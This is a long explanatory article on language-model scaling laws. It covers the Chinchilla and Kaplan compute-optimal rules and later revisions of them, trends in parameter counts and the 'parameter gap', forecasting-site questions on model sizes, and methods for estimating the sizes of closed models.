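At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. The best size for a compute budget of C FLOP is therefore √(C/120) parameters. With GPT-3's training compute of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, the best size is 51 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens.

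| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 34 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |
| PaLM | 540 billion | about 780 billion | 1.4 | 145 billion |
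| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 70 billion |

By this calculation, every large dense model before Chinchilla was three to six times too big. GPT-3 would still have been too big at 4 tokens per parameter, the low end of the range that Besiroglu and colleagues allow for much larger runs. At that ratio, it should have had about 115 billion parameters.

The table below uses the corrected formula to give the two penalties for each model, with totals calculated before rounding. These are estimates of how each model would have scored on DeepMind's training text, and they extrapolate far beyond the models used for the fit, which had at most 16 billion parameters.

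| Model | Penalty for too few parameters | Penalty for too little text | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.191 |
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.178 |
| 51 billion parameters at GPT-3's compute | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.175 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |

For the three earlier models, having too little text added two to three times as much to the loss as having too few parameters, and adding parameters could not reduce that part of the loss. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained Megatron-Turing NLG with 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. According to the formula, a 51-billion-parameter model trained with GPT-3's compute would have reached a slightly lower loss than Megatron-Turing NLG.

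### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla. Their estimates of the best model size for Gopher's training compute ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they chose the top of the range. The table gives scores in percent. The GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG scores on RACE-h, the high-school reading exams, were measured with a different prompt format and aren't comparable with DeepMind's.

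| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Megatron-Turing NLG | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, school and professional subjects, 5 examples | 43.9 | 60.0 | | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 tasks | | 54.4 | | 65.1 |
| RACE-h, few-shot | 46.8 | 71.6 | 47.9 | 82.3 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge, 64 examples | 71.2 | 61.3 | | 72.3 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 29.9 | 28.2 | | 35.5 |
| BoolQ, zero-shot | 60.5 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 83.7 |
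| Winogrande, zero-shot | 70.2 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 74.9 |
| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 76.2 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| PIQA, zero-shot | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 81.8 |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. Its average score was higher than the 63.4% that competitive forecasters had predicted for June 2023, which was still fifteen months away. On LAMBADA, it scored within half a point of Google's PaLM (77.9%), which has nearly eight times as many parameters and took more than four times as much compute to train.

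The general-knowledge results are the most surprising, because the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but scored 11 percentage points higher on TriviaQA, so Gopher must have had room to store more facts. It probably hadn't seen many facts often enough to learn them, and the same was likely true of GPT-3.

Training on more text did not improve every result. Chinchilla scored 32% on college mathematics, below Gopher's 37%. It also scored 32% on high-school mathematics, above Gopher's 24% but not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It was no less likely than Gopher to write toxic text unprompted.

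The comparison isn't perfectly clean, for several reasons:

- By the compute rule, Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and Gopher 5.0 × 10²³, so "the same compute" is off by about 17%. DeepMind (2022) gave 1.3 trillion training tokens in its own summary of the work, which would halve the gap. By the corrected formula, 17% more compute lowers the loss by only 0.004.
- DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a newer optimiser and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes clearly lowered the loss.
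- Chinchilla saw four to five times as much text, so it had more chances to see test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on pure text-prediction scores and more on tests such as MMLU.

The corrected formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss would be about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but on the general web pages in the Pile, a public collection of text, it was 3.5% lower. This gap suggests that the optimiser may have mattered. The formula may also underestimate how much training on so little text hurt Gopher's performance, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fits worst for models with very few tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had only this one pair of large models and none of intermediate size to check against, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

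### Why Kaplan's advice was different

The two groups had trained hundreds of models between them but gave incompatible advice. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it over the course of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and used the loss partway through as an estimate for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so short training looked worse than it was. This would favour small models trained for longer at low compute budgets but not at high ones, and so would make the best model size seem to grow too fast as budgets increased.

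*Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a version of this explanation in 2026, but two 2024 studies tested it and found that it was not the main cause.

Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song argue in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that most of the gap comes from the embedding table, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their parameter counts. Under a formula they fitted to DeepMind's models, a model with 10 million other parameters has another 10 million in its table, while a model with a billion has only about 47 million more. The larger model is therefore 100 times the size of the smaller by Kaplan's count, but 52 times by the full count. Leaving out the table also understates the compute of small models. Together, the two effects make the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

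To check that this was enough to explain the difference, they simulated Kaplan's study. They used the corrected Chinchilla formula to generate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and left the embeddings out of the count. The best model size then grew as compute to the power 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original fit, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five models of up to 4.6 million parameters. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings included and 0.74 without them. Changing the learning-rate schedule to match DeepMind's raised the exponent only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested it would lower it.

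Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated Kaplan's study on two collections of web text. They also found that the missing embedding compute mattered most, but they identified two smaller errors. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises, for models of every size, and it was too long for the small ones. They also hadn't tuned the optimiser separately for each size. After correcting all three errors, Porian and colleagues got excellent agreement with Chinchilla. They also found that carefully lowering the learning rate wasn't essential.

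The two studies, one mostly algebra and the other mostly experiment, agree, which makes a strong case for their explanation. Kaplan's exponent was therefore a fair description of small models when parameters are counted his way. The mistake was applying it to models a hundred times larger, where the embedding table no longer matters and the exponent should have dropped to about 0.5.

### A larger model as a worse use of compute

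Before Chinchilla, a higher parameter count in a dense model was a rough sign of a better one, because more parameters usually meant more compute and Kaplan's rule was to use extra compute for more parameters. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat a 530-billion-parameter model trained with about one and a half times as much compute. After that, a bigger model trained on the usual 300 billion tokens was a sign that the lab had used its compute badly.

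By the training-curve and fixed-budget estimates, 175 billion parameters was the optimal size only for a model trained on 3.7 to 4.3 trillion tokens, with 12 to 14 times GPT-3's training compute. A dense model with a trillion parameters needed about 21 trillion tokens and more than 200 times Gopher's compute. Under the rule, a lab with 100 times as much compute should build a model only 10 times as large, so model size would grow much more slowly than compute.

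Smaller models also need less memory and computation to run. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes and Gopher 560. Chinchilla needs a quarter as much arithmetic as Gopher to generate each token.

### Revisions of the ratio in 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly supports increasing model size and training text together, but not a universal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the training setup and curve-fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions.

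Text quality seems to be one influence on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two collections of web text, with no significant trend as compute increased. This fits an earlier finding by the Chinese company DeepSeek that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. At 11 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have suited a model of about 69 billion parameters, still well under half GPT-3's size.

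*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) offers a reason why the ratio of tokens to parameters might vary while the two still grow at the same rate. It fits both penalties with the same exponent, one third, so the best number of tokens is always proportional to the number of parameters, and the penalties' coefficients determine the ratio. With this exponent, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. The paper reports that this form fits DeepMind's data well.

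A more serious objection concerns the Chinchilla formula itself, which adds the two penalties as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined two sets of training runs, 538 in all, and found that increasing size and text together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a power, which they fitted along with the other numbers:

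loss ≈ E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The change cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other set.

Videau and colleagues report that the two formulas predict increasingly different best ratios as compute grows, with a hundredfold difference at the scale of the largest training runs. Their own formula's ratio followed the measured trend more closely, which is a reason to distrust ratios extrapolated from the Chinchilla formula far beyond the runs it was fitted to. But the largest model they used to check their predictions had 25 billion parameters, so their formula is also an extrapolation at the scale of the largest runs.

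For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear which parameters to count. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* argues that laws fitted to dense models don't apply to them. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) varied the number of experts while holding compute fixed. Accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter, but at any given ratio, models that sent each token to more experts did better.

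The rule also ignores the compute needed to run a model after training, because it only finds the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Counting that compute can favour a much smaller model trained for much longer. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the argument to models that answer each question many times. When the budget includes those repeated answers, the best choice is a smaller model trained on far more text than the rule of 20 gives.

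## Parameter counts: the measured trend, the forecasts and the outcome

The largest dense language model had 117 million parameters in June 2018 (GPT-1) and 540 billion in April 2022 (PaLM), about 4,600 times as many. The largest parameter count doubled about every two months from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then about every 14 months from GPT-3 to PaLM.

The table sets the main models side by side. "All" marks a dense model.

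| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | all | | |
| BERT | October 2018 | 340 million | all | | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | | |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | all | 157 billion | 7.8 × 10²¹ |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | all | | |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 17 billion | all | 157 billion | 1.6 × 10²² |
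| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | | |
| Switch-C | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | | |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | 5 to 8 billion (estimate) | at most 1 trillion | at most 5 × 10²² |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | 10 trillion | | about 20 billion (estimate) | |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 530 billion | all | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
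| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | all | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 600 billion | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | all | about 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | all | | |
| GLM-130B | July 2022 | 130 billion | all | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
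| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | all | | |

In the table, M6-10T has the most parameters, Chinchilla was trained on the most text, and PaLM used the most compute. From GPT-1 to Switch-C, total parameters rose about 13,000-fold but active parameters only 13-fold. A growth rate fitted to the column of totals therefore mixes two quantities that grew at very different rates.

### One fitted trend or two

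In 2021 Epoch AI gathered the parameter counts of 139 machine learning systems dating back to 1952. It estimated that those of language models began growing faster sometime between 2016 and 2018, going from doubling about every 18 months to doubling every four to eight months. It warned that mixture-of-experts models can reach high parameter counts with far less compute per parameter.

A year later Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, enlarged the dataset to 238 systems of all kinds, including image recognition and game playing. A system qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, set a new best result, was widely considered historically important, or was used in an important product. They usually took only the largest model from each publication, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of parameter count against date.

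| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 39.7 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 4.0 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 8.0 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | no trend | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in (logarithmic) size that the release date accounts for. An R² of 0.31 means that a system's release date is a fairly weak guide to its size. The narrow range for the single trend, 3.5 to 4.3 months, covers only uncertainty about the slope of the line, not whether a single line is the right description.

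Villalobos and colleagues preferred to see two groups, a lower one that continued the old trend at a faster pace and a separate group of very large models that appeared in 2020 and then stopped growing. The largest sparse models came early, and without Switch and GShard the trend line for large language models is completely flat. The doubling time for this group is meaningless because calculating it involves dividing by a slope near zero. The paper's table gives 209 months, and their summary on Epoch AI's website gives minus 14.2.

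They also warned that splitting a small dataset by both date and size risks overfitting. A model in the lower group cannot exceed 20 billion parameters, whatever its date, so splitting by size also flattens the line in each group, even if all the models follow a single trend. The lower group's true doubling time may well have been shorter than eight months.

### The parameter gap

A nearly empty range, from 20 to 70 billion parameters, separates the two groups. Villalobos and colleagues called it the parameter gap. When GPT-3 came out, the gap ran from Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, a tenfold range. FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, lowered the upper edge in 2021, and Chinchilla then lowered it to 70 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B, from the open-source group EleutherAI, raised the lower edge to 20 billion.

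To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial histories, each with 238 systems scattered randomly around an exponential trend, and measured the widest gap in each. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000. They must have extrapolated from the simulated distribution, because 10,000 runs can't directly measure a probability that small. For language models alone, the probability was 2%. The dataset had only 71 language models, 12 of them above the gap.

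The gap is also partly a product of the counting rules. Google trained a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, but it didn't count because a larger PaLM appeared in the same paper. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model met none of the criteria for inclusion. Still, very few papers had a model of this size as their largest, and Villalobos and colleagues considered five explanations:

- Derek Jones, who first noticed the gap, suggested that above about 50 billion parameters it pays to use a purpose-built supercomputer instead of rented hardware. But developers trained most models on both sides of the gap on chips that cloud companies rent out.
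- Up to about 20 billion parameters, a model can train inside one server. Beyond that it has to run across several, which takes a lot of engineering whether the model has 30 billion parameters or 300 billion, so a mid-sized model is poor value. The threshold is real, but the developers whom the researchers consulted did not name it as a major factor.
- A 20-billion-parameter model can run on a single GPU after training and a 40-billion one can't. EleutherAI gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion.
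- Rich companies might build large models and everyone else small ones. This doesn't explain why the rich companies also skipped the middle, and DeepMind and Microsoft both published models with far fewer than 20 billion parameters.
- GPT-3 was ten times larger than any language model before it. A lab that wanted to beat it needed something at least as big or a new idea, and a lab that didn't want to compete had no reason to go near that size.

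The last explanation has the most support. Most models above the gap set records for generating English or Chinese text, while those below it were built for other purposes, such as working with Arabic or Japanese text or testing a new training technique. One weakness is that Word2Vec, an earlier language system, was also ten times larger than its predecessors, and no gap followed. The researchers thought that server limits and competition with GPT-3 probably both contributed.

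OPT-175B and BLOOM show how strong a target GPT-3's size had become. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs so that more researchers could study a model of this kind. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer reserved for academic research. Neither group needed to set a size record, and each wanted other people to use its model, yet they chose 175 and 176 billion parameters. Ease of use can't have determined OPT-175B's size, because the model needs 16 GPUs to run.

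By Chinchilla's compute-optimal rule, the best model sizes for the compute used to train GPT-3 and Gopher were both inside the gap. Labs had left that range empty, probably in part because Kaplan's scaling law favored models of GPT-3's size or larger.

Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to close within a couple of years as other fields caught up. They also predicted that after a sudden jump in size, smaller models would no longer be competitive on the same tests, at least where scaling laws are reliable. The second prediction soon failed. By late 2024, one of the best open models had 70 billion parameters and beat the original GPT-4.

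### Extending the line from GPT-3

At the fitted doubling time of 4.0 months, parameter counts would have grown from GPT-3's 175 billion to 100 trillion in 9.2 doublings, or 37 months, reaching that size in June 2023. The table shows the same calculation for the other fits and extends each one to July 2026.

| Assumption | Reaches 100 trillion | Size in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4.0 months | June 2023 | about 60,000 trillion |
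| Doubling every 8.0 months | mid-2026 | about 100 trillion |
| No growth above the gap | never | 175 billion |
| Largest open model released by then | | 2.8 trillion |

All three assumptions come from one dataset, but the projections based on them end up differing by a factor of up to several hundred thousand. When GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, the projection with a 4.0-month doubling time had reached almost 60 trillion parameters. GPT-4's reported size is a thirtieth of that.

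Besides the poor fit, the extrapolation has a basic fault: its line describes the typical notable system, and GPT-3 was far from typical. The line is steep because the dataset had many small systems at the start and a cluster of huge ones at the end, but developers only occasionally make a jump like GPT-3's. Memory also limited how large models could be. By the estimate Villalobos and colleagues used, training a dense trillion-parameter model takes 3,072 GPUs. Summit, then the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the world, had 27,648, enough for a model with about nine trillion parameters.

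### How a 100-trillion-parameter model came to count

Metaculus is a website that pools people's forecasts on a question and then settles the question by fixed criteria. Its users and those of Manifold, a similar site, have been forecasting parameter counts since 2020.

| Question | Opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will anyone train a 100-trillion-parameter model before 2026? | February 2020 | 90% | yes, March 2022 |
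| Will anyone train a dense one before 2026? | January 2023 | 28%, later 15% | closed January 2026, no such model announced |
| When will a 100-billion language model be open for commercial use? | July 2020 | December 2021 | June 2022 |
| How large will the latest Wu Dao be before 2024? | March 2022 | 4.4 trillion | 1.75 trillion |
| How large will GPT-4 be? | December 2022 | 1.77 trillion | ambiguous |
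| How large will the largest model before 2030 be? | June 2020 | about 1,000 trillion | open |

Barnett (2020) posed the question *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* on Metaculus twelve days after Microsoft announced Turing-NLG. The record was then 17 billion parameters, so 100 trillion was nearly 6,000 times higher. The 203 forecasters finally gave it a 90% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question as yes on 28 March 2022, almost four years before the deadline.

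On paper this strongly supports extrapolation, since even the 4.0-month line from GPT-3 would have taken until 2023, but it means much less in practice. Metaculus's summary of the question doesn't name the model that settled it. The most likely candidate is BaGuaLu, with a claimed 174 trillion parameters. News of it was circulating at the time, and a blog post titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduced a report on it on 2 April, five days after the result.

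If BaGuaLu did settle the question, the event the forecasters correctly predicted was a speed test. The question's title uses the word "trained" without specifying how long the training must last.

In a Manifold market titled *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*, one participant asked whether it would count to merge 1,400 copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, into a single mixture of experts and train the result briefly. Another answered that it would if the total reached 100 trillion. With the 70-billion-parameter version, 1,400 copies come to 98 trillion, so about 30 more would be needed. Such a model would take up a lot of disk space and should be no better than Llama 2 at most tasks.

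Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) counts only dense models, so a sparse model cannot qualify. Under the compute-optimal rule, training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would take about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly four million times as much as GPT-3. Training it on only 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, would still take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 600 times as much as GPT-3.

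The forecast fell from 28%, with 35 forecasters, to 24% with 54 and 15% with 70. It was still 15% at the end of October 2025 or later, which was far too high, because at most a couple of months remained and no developer had announced a dense model within a factor of a hundred of the target. Some forecasters had probably not updated their predictions in a long time.

### Open models, Wu Dao and GPT-4

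isinlor (2020), in *When will a language model with at least 100B parameters be open*, asked Metaculus users two months after GPT-3 when a model of that class would be open to everyone, including companies. The median forecast was 8 December 2021 and the answer was 23 June 2022, half a year later. The date matches the release of YaLM-100B by the Russian company Yandex.

Meta had announced OPT-175B seven weeks earlier, but it did not release the full model's weights (the values of its parameters) to the public. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), forecasters gave a 1% chance of a leak or a hack, and neither happened that year. Academics could study a model of this size before one was available for commercial use, so the date when models of GPT-3's size became generally available depends on which use is meant.

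In March 2022, 39 forecasters predicted the size of the successor to Wu Dao 2.0, China's largest model. Their median forecast in Metaculus' *How many parameters will the latest version of the Chinese Wu Dao* (2022) was 4.4 trillion parameters, about two and a half times the size of Wu Dao 2.0, with half of the probability between 1.8 and 7.9 trillion.

In January 2024, Metaculus recorded the answer as 1.75 trillion, the size of Wu Dao 2.0. But by then BAAI had released Wu Dao 3.0, whose language models have at most 33 billion parameters. If the question is read literally, the correct answer was about fifty times smaller than the recorded one. The question's scale started at 1.75 trillion, so forecasters could give only a single total probability for all smaller values, which they put at 22%. Whoever set the scale had not considered that a newer version might have far fewer parameters.

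Beck (2022) opened the Metaculus question *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* in the last days of 2022, and 70 forecasters settled on 1,765 billion. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, so Metaculus closed the question as ambiguous in January 2025.

The forecast is very close to the 1.8 trillion that unofficial reports have given for GPT-4 since its launch. The match probably doesn't reflect much foresight, because forecasters could change their answers until January 2025 and had plenty of time to read the reports. One participant in the Manifold market on 100 trillion parameters wrote that GPT-4 "was 1.8 trillion". The number is widely repeated but unconfirmed, and Metaculus needed a confirmed one.

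The same thing has happened to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Traders in the Manifold market *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* put the chance at 93%, and the market was still open in May 2026. It closes in 2030, but will probably be hard to settle if OpenAI never publishes the figure.

### The largest model before 2030

A week after GPT-3 appeared, Metaculus opened a question on how many parameters the largest machine learning model trained before 2030 would have. The median forecast has moved between about 900 trillion and 2,100 trillion, and Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020) shows it at 1,030 trillion.

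Whether that forecast is reasonable depends on which models count. The largest open model of July 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and growing from there to a quadrillion by the end of 2029 would take a doubling every five months. Nothing since GPT-3 suggests that useful models will grow that fast. But if BaGuaLu's 174 trillion parameters count, reaching a quadrillion by then would take only a sixfold increase, or a doubling about every 16 months.

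The forecasters seem to have counted BaGuaLu. Their lower quartile is about 190 trillion parameters, just above BaGuaLu's 174 trillion, which is what we would expect if most of them treated that figure as a minimum. The question's title covers any machine learning model, so a recommendation system could settle it as easily as a language model. A single supercomputer team with a spare week could also settle it by training a model just to set a record. The forecast is therefore nearly useless for predicting the size of frontier language models.

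### Why the leading models shrank after GPT-4

Erdil assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3, which came out two years and nine months earlier. If that figure is right, parameter counts doubled roughly every ten months between the two models, much more slowly than in either fit from 2022. Erdil estimates that the leading models of 2024 were several times smaller than GPT-4, whereas the same pace would have led to close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of that year.

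In December 2024, the two open models with the highest scores on a combined index of tests were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense models. The largest leading open model, Llama 3.1, has 405 billion.

Erdil estimated the parameter counts of closed models from their prices and speeds. A chip has to read a model's active parameters from memory for every token it generates, so a smaller model runs faster and costs less to serve.

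| Model | Price per million output tokens | Speed, tokens per second | Erdil's estimate of total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | | 1.8 trillion (reported) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to about 55 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | $10 | 100 to 150 | about 200 billion |

He compared these prices with a model of the lowest cost of serving scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on NVIDIA's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. He estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. He thought this could be off by a factor of two, and the Claude figure is more of a guess, because the price includes a profit margin that outsiders don't know. If GPT-4's reported size is wrong, the estimates based on it are wrong too.

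Erdil gives four causes for the reversal:

- **Demand.** After ChatGPT took off, companies spent far more on running models than they had planned for. That favours a smaller model trained on more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. Meta did this between Llama 2 and Llama 3, when it raised training compute and kept the size at 70 billion. Labs can also train a small model on text that a large one has written, a technique called distillation, and Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both did so.
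- **The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's.**
- **Reasoning models.** OpenAI's newer models may write ten tokens of working for each token the user sees. People can't read faster than a large model writes, but they do notice when it has to write eleven times as much, so speed becomes worth more.
- **Synthetic text.** A lab can spend compute on generating good training text instead of on a larger model. This raises the compute behind each training token without changing the ratio of tokens to parameters.

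Only some of these could continue. Labs could switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's only once, and Erdil doubted that demand would jump as suddenly again. He also expected better hardware to increase model sizes, since larger models tend to gain more from a bigger reasoning budget.

### Erdil's forecasts of December 2024

Erdil estimated about an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He estimated about a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

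He thought a model with 100 trillion parameters was technically possible even on existing hardware. A version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times could probably generate 10 to 20 tokens per second at $3,000 per million output tokens, which is close to the cost of hiring a person for the same task. He guessed, without much confidence, that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, would be better for most customers.

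The forecast for the next generation can't be scored properly, because the companies he named published no sizes. The only figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, comes from ITC.ua's *Alibaba introduces Qwen-3 AI with 1 trillion parameters*, which gives 5 to 7 trillion as probable but cites no source. The forecast did poorly among models with a disclosed size. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max-Preview and Kimi K2, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, both had just over a trillion parameters in 2025, well short of 1.8 trillion.

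The forecast of slow growth runs until about 2028 and looks accurate so far. A tenfold increase over GPT-4's reported size would be 18 trillion parameters, and no developer has released an open model with 3 trillion or more.

### Open models in 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that the previous leaders in China, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, had 1.6 trillion each, and that MiniMax was planning a model with 2.7 trillion. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, found Kimi K3 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October, after three more weeks of training. The model has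 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | | reported, unconfirmed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all | disclosed |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | disclosed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | | disclosed |
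| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 9.7 or about 1.5 trillion | | estimates from one method |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | | disclosed |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | disclosed |

Growth in total parameters since 2021 appears small. Kimi K3 is 1.6 times the size of Wu Dao 2.0, which BAAI announced five years earlier, and M6-10T is more than three times the size of Kimi K3. The increase from Wu Dao 2.0 to Kimi K3 would imply a doubling time of seven or eight years, which is slower growth than Villalobos and colleagues measured for the decades before 2018. From GPT-3 to Kimi K3, the doubling time is about 18 months.

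Neither figure shows much about how the models have changed. Kimi K2 has nearly six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses 32 billion of them for each token, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3 uses. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. By the compute rule, its training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times as much as GPT-3's and slightly more than PaLM's. Wu Dao 2.0 had more parameters in total than Kimi K2 but was trained with at most a sixtieth of the compute.

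The trillion-parameter models of 2021 were large mostly in the storage they needed, and they were trained on too little text for their size. By 2025, a model with a trillion parameters was trained on enough text, at about 15 tokens per parameter, counting both active and inactive parameters.

### Closed models and the limits of guessing

Li estimated from a test of obscure facts that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the study with Li's code, corrected two problems, and got about 1.5 trillion.

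Li gave a point for a right answer, nothing for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer, and averaged the results over seven tiers of difficulty. The score A of models with known sizes rose with the logarithm of N, their parameter count in billions:

A ≈ 0.147 × log₁₀ N + 0.132

A model with a trillion parameters should therefore score about 0.57. To estimate the size of a closed model, one turns the formula around:

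N ≈ 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

A tenfold increase in parameters adds only 0.147 to the score, so a score that is too high by 0.05 more than doubles the estimated parameter count. GPT-5.5 would need a score of about 0.72 to get an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters. The largest model used to fit the line, DeepSeek V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate also extends the line to six times that size.

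The bigger of the two problems affected the scores of small models. These models often guess wrongly on hard questions instead of refusing, so they should get negative scores on the hard tiers. Li wrote in his paper that such scores stayed negative, but his code raised them to zero. This lifted the average score for models under a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, while the average for large models rose only from 0.51 to 0.57.

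The fitted line was therefore too flat, so a closed model that scored slightly above the best open ones had to be enormously larger to explain the difference. Removing the floor nearly doubled the score gained from a tenfold increase in size, to about 0.28, so the same lead implied a much smaller model. It also worsened the fit, lowering R² from 0.92 to 0.82, and widened the uncertainty.

The other problem was bad questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places share a name. For example, one question asks which country Cape Simpson is in, and the expected answer is Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists had a similar defect.

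Li's original method gave xAI's Grok 4.20 an estimate of 110 billion parameters when the model answered directly and 540 billion when it could reason first, though its actual parameter count is the same either way.

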